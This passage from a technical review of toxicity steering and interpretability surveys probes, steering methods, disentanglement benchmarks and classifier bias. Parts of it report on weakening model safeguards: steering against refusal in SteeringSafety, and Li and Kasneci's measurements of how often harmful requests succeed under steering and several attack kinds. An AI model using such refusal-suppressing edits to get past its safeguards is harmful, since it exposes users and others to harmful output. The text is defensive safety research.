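GLOSS also does not remove toxicity from the representation, because the attention steps and the unedited early layers can still add it to the hidden state. A list of bad words will favour directions for swearing over directions for abuse in polite language, although the team notes that another toxicity signal could replace the list.

### Directions taken from toxic tokens

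*Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* finds directions from individual tokens instead of sentence pairs. It argues that directions found by comparing averages may predict toxicity without causing it, so it uses gradients. For each token that its masking test marks as toxic, it computes the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the last-layer hidden state h. A singular value decomposition of these gradients gives the main directions. Each generation step then replaces h with h − βPh, where P is the projection onto these directions.

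Apart from a final rescaling, the gradient for token y is r_y − φ(h), where r_y is the token's row in the output matrix and φ(h) is the average row, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The subspace is therefore built mainly from the rows of the toxic words. Changing the hidden state within this subspace is bound to change the probabilities of those words, but this does not show how earlier layers made them likely.

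With β = 0.5, toxicity in Mistral-7B fell from 50.4 to 31.4 per cent and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 9.2. Applying the edit only when a classifier predicted toxicity reduced toxicity further, to 28.6 per cent, and raised perplexity less, to 8.6. Average accuracy on seven reasoning and comprehension tasks hardly changed.

The method barely lowered toxicity on GPT-2 medium, from 54.3 to 53.9 per cent. The paper suggests that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control. That seems unlikely, since ProFS reduced the same model's toxicity to 24.5 per cent in the same comparison, and Lee and colleagues had nearly halved it by subtracting one probe vector. The method's gradients probably did not capture the directions that affect toxicity in GPT-2.

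### Following a gradient or adding a fixed direction

*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) introduced PPLM, which steers with a discriminator while the model writes. The discriminator is a linear classifier trained on the average hidden state of labelled texts. At each token, PPLM changes the history H, the stored vectors through which attention uses earlier tokens. The change ΔH starts at zero and follows the gradient that makes the desired attribute a more likely:

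ΔH ← ΔH + α ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH) / ‖∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)‖^γ

*Truth Forest* (2023) explains that in PPLM, α is the step size and γ controls the normalisation. With γ = 0, the step shrinks as the discriminator assigns the attribute a higher probability, as does the gradient from a frozen discriminator during training. With γ = 1, every step has length α, even when the text is already polite.

PPLM repeats the step several times for stronger control, then chooses a token and starts again. *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models* (2020) describes a second gradient that keeps the text likely under the unmodified model. Without it, the classifier could push the hidden states to values that make the model write nonsense. Computing these gradients makes PPLM slow, as Kwak and colleagues' timings showed.

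*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) avoids the gradients by fixing the direction in advance. The method was designed to make models more truthful, but Li and colleagues applied it to toxicity in their 4chan experiments. It shifts the output z of the K attention heads whose probes are most accurate:

z ← z + α s v

Here v is the chosen direction and s is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, so α = 5 means a shift of five standard deviations if v has length one. The direction can be either the probe's weights or the difference between the two class means. The difference of means is the more natural choice, because the weights form a reading vector and adding them involves the type mismatch that Park and colleagues criticised. With either direction, the shift is the same for every input.

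A direction need not come from a classifier of hidden states at all. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, add small random changes to the vectors of the prompt's tokens, let the model continue each version, and score the continuations for toxicity. With X for the prompt's vectors, Φ(X) for the resulting score, U for a random change and μ for its size, they estimate the gradient as the average of

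U · [Φ(X + μU) − Φ(X)] / μ

The method usually takes fewer than four steps against this gradient and stops when the score falls below 0.5. It measures the effect on the model's text directly, which rules out directions that predict toxicity without affecting it. But because the method optimises against the toxicity scorer, a low score from the same scorer is poor evidence that the text improved.

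### Choosing heads by necessity and sufficiency

An attention head may contribute little to generating toxic text even if a probe trained on it detects toxicity accurately. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces probe accuracy with an estimate of the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). For a feature that is on or off, PNS is the probability that the text would be toxic with the feature on and non-toxic with it off. If switching a feature on raised the chance of toxicity from 20 to 70 per cent and never made a toxic text non-toxic, its PNS would be 0.5.

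Computing PNS exactly would require seeing each text both ways, so the team uses a lower bound from earlier work. They predict the toxicity label from a head's output and from a summary of the shared context, which a variational autoencoder compresses into 32 numbers. Let aᵢ be the head's contribution to the prediction for text i and bᵢ the context's contribution, both measured from their averages, and let τ² be the variance of the prediction error. The head's score is

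(1 / 2τ²) Σᵢ (aᵢ² + 2aᵢbᵢ)

Since a² + 2ab = (a + b)² − b², the score measures how much more the predictions vary when the head's contribution is added to the context's. Computing it does not involve changing any head. The score is a more careful measure of prediction than probe accuracy, but it is causal only if the assumptions hold, and Wang and colleagues say they do not claim full causal identification.

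The experiments covered four models and three datasets. Average toxicity over the 12 combinations was 0.293 without steering, 0.246 with heads chosen by probe accuracy and 0.220 with heads chosen by PNS. PNS gave lower toxicity than probe accuracy in all 12, which is good evidence that it picks somewhat better heads, but the margin depends on the settings. For Mistral-7B on one dataset, toxicity was 0.248 with the reported 5 heads, 0.306 with 10 and 0.046 with 18, though with 18 heads perplexity rose from about 10 to 72. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.240, 0.203 and 0.184 for the three conditions, but with 60 texts, the difference between the two ways of choosing heads amounts to about one text.

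CausalDetox also fits the direction to the input. It finds the k training examples most similar to the prompt, averages the differences between their non-toxic and toxic versions, weighting closer examples more heavily, and mixes in a quarter of the global direction. On Llama-3-8B this lowered toxicity from 0.183 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. The reduction in toxicity needed 256 examples. With 64, toxicity was 0.236, worse than with the single global direction. These results weakly support the view that different kinds of abuse need different directions.

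The fine-tuning variant trains the selected heads to raise their own PNS score, which acts as a cooperative discriminator, and penalizes drift from the original model. Steering the fine-tuned heads gave a toxicity score of 0.169, slightly lower than the 0.183 from steering alone. Fine-tuning 18 heads without steering also lowered toxicity, from 0.250 to 0.220. This is surprising because nothing in the objective discourages toxic text, but the drop is smaller than the reported standard deviation of the original score (0.034). In Wang and colleagues' figures for 36 heads, fine-tuning accounts for about a quarter of the total gain and steering for the rest, although they credit fine-tuning with most of it.

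### The price in fluency

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared three steering methods, including inference-time intervention, with prompting and supervised fine-tuning. The experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. The two tasks were to make the models write about a given concept, such as carrots, and to prevent toxic replies to provocative prompts. A larger language model graded the results from 0 to 2, and its grades agreed reasonably well with human ones.

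When steering added a concept, the text usually lost its fluency, mostly by becoming repetitive. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Prompting and fine-tuning added concepts better and kept the text fluent. But all three steering methods removed more toxicity than prompting or fine-tuning did. Prompting may have done worse here because an instruction not to be toxic has to counteract a prompt that invites abuse.

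Steering also worked much less well on instruction-tuned models. It barely added concepts to them, though it still reduced toxicity somewhat. The instruction-tuned models in CausalDetox also showed modest reductions. This matters because the models people talk to are instruction-tuned, while most of the large reductions in this section come from base models.

Across 48 combinations of model and method, the study found zero rank correlation between the perplexity of the generated text and its judged fluency. This affects how we should read many detoxification results. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it gets a low perplexity. One continuation that only repeated "carrots are carrot" scored 4.3, while a graceful sentence about a rabbit scored 17.5. The ratio of different words to total words tracked fluency far better, with a correlation of 0.81, though this may partly reflect how often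 the tested methods failed by producing repetitive text.

This criticism applies to perplexity measured on a model's own output, as in CausalDetox. Lee and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Duan and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia text instead, so repetition in the model's output could not distort their results. But that measures only how well the edited model predicts text it didn't write. A model could score well and still write badly after a toxic prompt, where the edit has the most to change.

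### Prediction and use

How much do the successful interventions tell us about the directions a model uses? Those at the last layer tell us little. Subtracting a fixed multiple α of a probe's weights w changes the score of token y to

(h − αw) · r_y = h · r_y − α(w · r_y)

Apart from the final rescaling, this subtracts the same amount from a given word's score in every context. It is in effect a weighted list of discouraged words, and it would work even if no earlier part of the model used w.

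Deleting directions from the middle layers is a better test, because later layers then have to work without them. The GLOSS result, with its random control, is good evidence that models use some of the deleted directions when they write toxic text. About half the toxicity remained, which is evidence that they use other directions too. Patching is a useful complementary check. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 256 neurons best aligned with a toxicity probe accounted for only 3 per cent of DPO's effect, although they had seemed the obvious mechanism.

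Prediction may be enough for monitoring, provided it stays accurate when the model changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, a different attribute from toxicity. He then applied the probes unchanged to reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, fine-tuning the same base models on text written by a stronger model. Although the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, the probes' AUC, which was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models, changed by at most 0.011. On a second collection of prompts, the changes were larger but still small, from −0.015 to +0.042.

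A probe can still work after such a rotation because it uses only one component of the hidden state. Suppose the probe's weights are (1, 0), and the unsafe and safe prompts lie around (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the base model. If distillation moves them to (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5), the direction between the two groups turns by 30 degrees, but the gap between the probe's outputs shrinks only from 2 to 1.74. The real probes kept even more of the available separation than this calculation predicts.

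The evidence about what the probes detect is less reassuring. The training prompts were designed to defeat keyword matching, with pairs such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", and on these the probes clearly beat a text-only classifier. On the second collection, their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 in AUC. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous on the base models, and 38 to 68 per cent on the distilled models. The ranking of prompts carried over better than the threshold did, so anyone reusing a probe should recalibrate its threshold.

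Tsatsos ran no interventions, and steering vectors may not carry over as well as probes. Any part of a rotation perpendicular to a probe's weights does not affect the probe's output, whereas a steering vector adds all of its components to the hidden state. After a rotation of 30 degrees, the old vector would still have 87 per cent of its length along the new direction, but it would also move the hidden state by half the vector's length in a perpendicular direction, which could change any other attributes represented there.

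## Benchmarks and audits of what else changes

Scores for toxicity and fluency can miss changes in other attributes, such as topic or dialect. To find these changes, researchers have to list the attributes in advance and test each one. They have done this most precisely for facts about cities, where the correct answers are easy to look up.

### Swapping one attribute between two cities

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test in *RAVEL* whether one part of a hidden state carries one attribute and no others. For example, Llama2-7B completes "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". They replace the part of the hidden state that is supposed to encode the continent with the same part from a run on "Tokyo is a large city". If the model now answers "Asia", that part affects which continent the model names. They then make the same swap while the model completes "People in Paris speak". The answer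 should still be "French", and if it becomes "Japanese", the part also carries the language.

The benchmark averages two scores:

- **Cause:** how often the swap gives the target attribute the second city's value.
- **Isolation:** how often the other attributes keep the first city's values.

It covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

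If the part is a set of directions, we can write them as the perpendicular, unit-length columns of a matrix Q. The swap is then

h′ = h_Paris + QQᵀ(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

Suppose Paris has the hidden state (1, 0.5) and Tokyo has (−1, −1). The model reads the continent with the vector (1, 0), where a positive result means Europe and a negative result means Asia. It reads the language with (0.6, 0.8), where positive means French and negative means Japanese. The table shows what happens to Paris when we swap one direction.

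| Direction swapped | New state | Continent reading | Language reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | 1.00, Europe | 1.00, French |
| (1, 0) | (−1, 0.5) | −1.00, Asia | −0.20, Japanese |
| (0.8, −0.6) | (0.44, 0.92) | 0.44, Europe | 1.00, French |
| (0.96, −0.28) | (−0.44, 0.92) | −0.44, Asia | 0.47, French |

Swapping the continent's reading vector changes both answers, while swapping a direction perpendicular to the language vector changes neither. The last direction passes both tests, but we probably wouldn't find it without knowing that the language should stay the same.

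Distributed alignment search, a supervised method, finds such directions by training Q until swaps produce the second city's value for the target attribute. A multi-task version adds a loss that penalizes changes to any other attribute. The table gives the average of the Cause and Isolation scores, as a percentage, for unseen entities and for unseen prompts.

| How the part was found | New entities | New prompts |
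|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Supervised choice of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Supervised alignment | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Supervised alignment, multi-task | 60.1 | 65.6 |

An edit that changed nothing would average about 50, with a Cause score of 0 and an Isolation score of about 100. The sparse autoencoder and the adversarial probe did no better than that. The adversarial probe looks for directions whose removal stops a linear classifier from detecting the attribute, so its low score is another sign that hiding an attribute and controlling it are different tasks.

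Isolation also varied by layer, rising for the country attribute from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. No supervised method could separate certain pairs of attributes, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude, although language and continent could be separated.

Some of the benchmark's goals also make little sense. A country determines its continent, so a perfect score requires the model to place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. In Park and colleagues' terms, country and continent are not causally separable. A toxicity version of this test should therefore check attributes that can vary independently of toxicity, such as topic or mention of a group.

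### Sparse autoencoders

Without using labels, a sparse autoencoder computes a mostly zero list of features f from a hidden state h and then rebuilds the state from them:

f = ReLU(W_E h + b_E)

ĥ = W_D f + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where λ sets the price of using features. Each column of W_D is the direction that one feature adds to the hidden state, and the usual design fixes its length at one. Huang and colleagues' autoencoder turned 4,096 numbers into 16,384 features.

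An autoencoder's sparsity penalty can work against separation when one attribute implies another. Suppose toxicity and threat each add a vector of length one, at right angles, and every threat is toxic. If each attribute has its own feature, the penalty for a threat is 1 + 1 = 2. If the threat feature instead points along the sum of the two vectors, it can represent a threat by itself, and the penalty falls to √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore lowers its penalty by switching off the "toxicity" feature for threats, an effect called feature absorption. Suppressing that feature would then leave threats untouched.

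In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured absorption and seven other properties, including the scores from *RAVEL*. They trained more than 200 autoencoders on two models, covering seven types of autoencoder and sizes from roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features. One of their tests resembles the problem with toxicity classifiers. They took a probe for a person's profession that had also learned to rely on gender, set a few gender-related features to zero, and checked whether the probe became more accurate about profession.

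Matryoshka autoencoders did best on separation. They learn broad and narrow features together, so a narrow feature is less likely to absorb a broad one. In Gemma-2-2B, they scored best on absorption, *RAVEL* and removing the unwanted correlation, at the usual levels of sparsity. Most other types got worse at separation as they grew, even though larger autoencoders rebuilt the hidden states more accurately, so the usual training target is a poor guide to separation. But Matryoshka's advantage at removing correlations did not appear in the much smaller Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of their tasks.

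*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared the approaches on reasoning tasks. In multiple-choice questions, for example, it tried to separate the position of the right answer from its letter. Swapping the position should make the model choose whatever letter is at the new position, while swapping the letter should make it choose the swapped-in letter regardless of position. The table shows how often swaps had the predicted effect on easy science questions, averaged over layers.

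| Method | Gemma-2, position | Gemma-2, letter | Llama-3.1, position | Llama-3.1, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised alignment | 76 | 88 | 74 | 88 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 82 | 69 | 85 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54 | 70 | 55 | 74 |

Autoencoder features did 9 to 14 points worse than the model's ordinary neurons here, though the paper's overall conclusion is only that they are no better. Supervised alignment did not do best on every task. On two-digit addition in Gemma-2, it averaged 31 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for neurons.

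Labels for what should change improved results across these benchmarks, and in *RAVEL* labels for what should stay the same improved them further. We would expect this from the theory of disentanglement. Needing the second kind of label is a problem for toxicity, because nobody has a complete list of the attributes that an edit should leave unchanged.

### Side effects across nine safety tests

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) chose such a list for chat models and measured every item on it. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods. Two delete a difference-of-means direction, and one of these then restores a baseline amount of it. A third adds a difference of means taken from multiple-choice prompts. The remaining two add principal components, at one layer or at several.

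The team steered for less bias, fewer hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) and less refusal. They scored the models from nine perspectives, using 18 datasets. Two perspectives cover bias, two cover hallucination, and the other five are refusal, social behaviour such as flattery, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. The team did not steer for toxicity, but their test of explicit bias is closely related to it, because it measures whether the model agrees with toxic statements about social groups from ToxiGen.

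Let y be the score on dataset d before steering and y′ the score after it. Two formulas summarise the results:

Effectiveness = average over target datasets of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Entanglement = √[average over all other datasets of (y′ − y)²]

Raising a target score from 0.80 to 0.85 closes a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, so effectiveness is 0.25. If scores on three other datasets change by +0.10, −0.10 and 0, entanglement is the root mean square of those changes, √(0.02 / 3), or about 0.08. Squaring keeps opposite changes from cancelling, but it also counts an improvement as a side effect.

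Siu and colleagues classified side effects as harmful, beneficial or zero, leaving out changes in political views, which have no agreed good direction. Of 990 side effects, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful ones were 52 per cent of the count but made up 84.3 per cent of the squared entanglement, because squaring gives more weight to large changes, which were mostly harmful.

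The 84.3 per cent figure depends heavily on steering against refusal. Adding up the published squares for each pair of steered and affected perspectives reproduces the figure, and about 72 per cent of the total comes from this one kind of steering. It deliberately makes a model less safe, so harm to other safety scores is expected. For steering against bias and hallucination alone, the harmful share is about 79 per cent. Side effects were therefore mostly harmful even when the goal was a good one, but they were much smaller.

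Steering against bias never closed more than 20 per cent of the gap, partly because the models started with high scores. It still changed how often Gemma and Qwen hallucinated. Reducing implicit bias in Qwen (stereotyped answers to ambiguous questions) could increase explicit bias when steering was limited to prompts that resembled the target, so a single "bias direction" is an unreliable way to reduce both.

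Steering against hallucination, which aimed to keep models faithful to a supplied passage, also shifted their political answers in different directions. Gemma's moved to the left and Llama's to the right, and the shifts across models ranged from 28 per cent leftward to 25 per cent rightward. Steered versions of Llama failed to give a valid answer to about two-thirds of the political questions, so the team compared the probabilities of the two options instead of the written answers. Users might therefore not see shifts of this size.

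The side effects depended on the method as well as the target. The two kinds of hallucination tested were stating unsupported facts and contradicting the passage. In Llama, two methods that targeted the first kind had opposite effects on the second. Reasoning hardly changed under any method, with entanglement below 2 per cent, so a developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed almost all the side effects.

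Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement, so a weak edit can score well if it changes little else. One method scored 8.37 for bias in Qwen and 7.05 in Gemma, among the best ratios in the study, although its absolute effect was low. Two safeguards helped limit entanglement. By default, the team rejected any edit that changed next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions too much, and removing this filter often more than doubled entanglement. Steering only on relevant prompts also helped with most targets, but not with bias, because prompts about bias were too similar to ordinary ones. Toxicity steering may have the same problem with harmless text that mentions a group.

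The team suggests superposition as the cause but did not test it. Correlations in the contrasting examples could produce the same pattern.

### Removing part of a side effect

Some of these side effects can be reduced without giving up steering. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, start from a vector v that changes some behaviour but also makes the model comply with more harmful requests. They learn one direction r of length one and remove it from the vector:

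v* = v − r(r · v)

The two-number example from the start shows why this can work. Removing the group vector (0.6, 0.8) from the edit (−1, 0) gives (−0.64, 0.48). Scaling this up to restore the full effect on toxicity gives (−1, 0.75), the harmless edit.

Li and Kasneci learn r through training instead of assuming that they know it. They train it to restore refusals of harmful requests under two constraints: the steered behaviour must stay close to the original, and refusals of harmless requests must not increase. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over three steered behaviours and seven kinds of attack.

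| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Standard refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The corrected vectors kept between 88 and 113 per cent of the intended effect on average, and false refusals rose by at most about four points. The learned direction also worked against three kinds of attack that were not in its training data. Removing the standard refusal direction did much less, so an edit may disturb an attribute through a different direction from the one already known for it.

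Li and Kasneci conclude that the safety cost is separable from the steering effect. Their results support a weaker claim. When both constraints were dropped, training produced a direction whose removal raised false refusals on one Llama vector by 50 points and destroyed the intended behaviour. The "harmful component" therefore depends partly on what the constraints protect. Removing one direction was also only partly sufficient. In a test on one vector, removing two made the model safer but cut the intended effect by more than half.

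Researchers could adapt the recipe to detoxification by protecting harmless texts that mention social groups. As with supervised alignment, they would have to decide in advance what to protect.

### Who bears the errors

In the 2021 paper *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied several detoxification methods, including PPLM and GeDi, and measured perplexity on tweets in African-American English, tweets in white-aligned English, and comments that mention minority groups. Detoxification made the models worse at predicting all of this text, but especially the African-American English and the comments about minorities. Because both dialect samples were tweets, informal style cannot by itself explain the gap between them. The researchers also had human judges rate the quality of the models' continuations, and they traced the failures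 to misleading correlations in the toxicity data.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues filtered a model's training text, filtered its output and steered it with PPLM. These simple measures greatly reduced toxicity as scored by Perspective, but they also made the model worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Human raters often disagreed with the high toxicity scores that remained after strong detoxification, so some of the text still being suppressed as toxic was harmless.

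Perplexity on Wikipedia would probably miss much of this damage, because Wikipedia contains very little dialect.

### From labels to hidden states

The damage starts in the labels. In the earlier collection of 100 comments, 80 per cent of those that mention a group are toxic, compared with 20 per cent of the rest. Take a harmless comment whose wording alone suggests odds of 1 to 4 that it is toxic. If wording and group mention are independent once we know whether a comment is toxic, a discriminator that fits these data multiplies the odds by 4 when the comment mentions a group and by ¼ when it does not:

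With a group: ¼ × 4 = 1, so p = 0.50

Without a group: ¼ × ¼ = 1/16, so p = 0.06

The same mild wording is borderline in one comment and clearly acceptable in the other. The discriminator's output is correct by the standard of its loss, so training it longer on these comments would not help. With 25 comments of each kind, both probabilities would be 0.20.

This bias then passes into the hidden states. A cooperative discriminator moves the hidden state of a comment labelled non-toxic by −ηpw, so it moves the harmless comment that mentions a group about 8.5 times as far as the other one. Because the discriminator uses group mention as evidence of toxicity, its weights w include a component for group mention. Training therefore moves non-toxic comments away from both toxicity and group mention, and moves toxic comments toward both. Making toxicity easier to read from the hidden states can thus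 tie it more closely to group mention.

The same argument applies to a dialect as to a group. The dialect may be linked to the label because annotators misread it, in which case the discriminator learns their error. In experiments with tweets, Elazar and Goldberg showed that classifiers pick up such cues easily.

### Correcting a toxicity classifier

Balancing the training comments would address the cause of the problem, but a developer may have only a finished classifier. *Gated Concept Adapters* tries to correct a classifier after training. Its classifier, built on the text encoder ModernBERT, learns concept dimensions from comments labelled for toxicity and predicts from those dimensions. The paper usually tests whether a model relies on its most influential dimensions by removing about ten of them. For toxic comments, removing the most influential dimensions lowered the predicted probability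 of toxicity by 0.35, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 0.003.

To reduce bias, the experimenters froze the whole model and learned one multiplier g for each concept's contribution to a label:

score = Σ cᵢ Wᵢ gᵢ + b + Δb

Here cᵢ is the concept's value, Wᵢ its original weight, b the original constant and Δb a small correction. Training doesn't require anyone to pick out "identity concepts" by hand. It starts with multipliers close to 1 and balances three aims: keeping the original predictions, reducing false alarms on comments that mention an identity, and reducing the change in score when one identity replaces another.

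The table gives averages over five runs. The first three rows are AUCs for pairs of one toxic and one harmless comment.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both comments mention an identity | 0.895 | 0.892 |
| Only the harmless comment does | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Only the toxic comment does | 0.970 | 0.951 |
| Mean score change when the identity is swapped | 0.448 | 0.236 |
| F1 for toxicity | 0.708 | 0.698 |

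The classifier became much less sensitive to which identity a comment mentions. It also made fewer errors when comparing a harmless comment that mentioned an identity with a toxic one that did not. It rated the harmless comment as more toxic in 6.6 per cent of these pairs, down from 9.5 per cent. But when only the toxic comment mentioned an identity, errors rose from 3.0 to 4.9 per cent. Among comments that mention an identity, the classifier got no better at telling abuse from harmless speech.

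We would see this pattern if the correction mostly lowered the scores of all comments that mention an identity. Fewer harmless comments would then be mistaken for toxic ones, but more abuse aimed at those groups would be missed, so the correction could both help and harm the same people. The paper describes the result as a trade-off and does not claim to have eliminated bias.

The correction also doesn't change the encoder, so the hidden states still contain information about identity. The experiment tested only a classifier, so it is still unclear whether a language model steered or trained with the corrected scores would treat dialects and identity mentions better. Finding out would require repeating the 2021 audits on that model and reporting results separately for each group and dialect.
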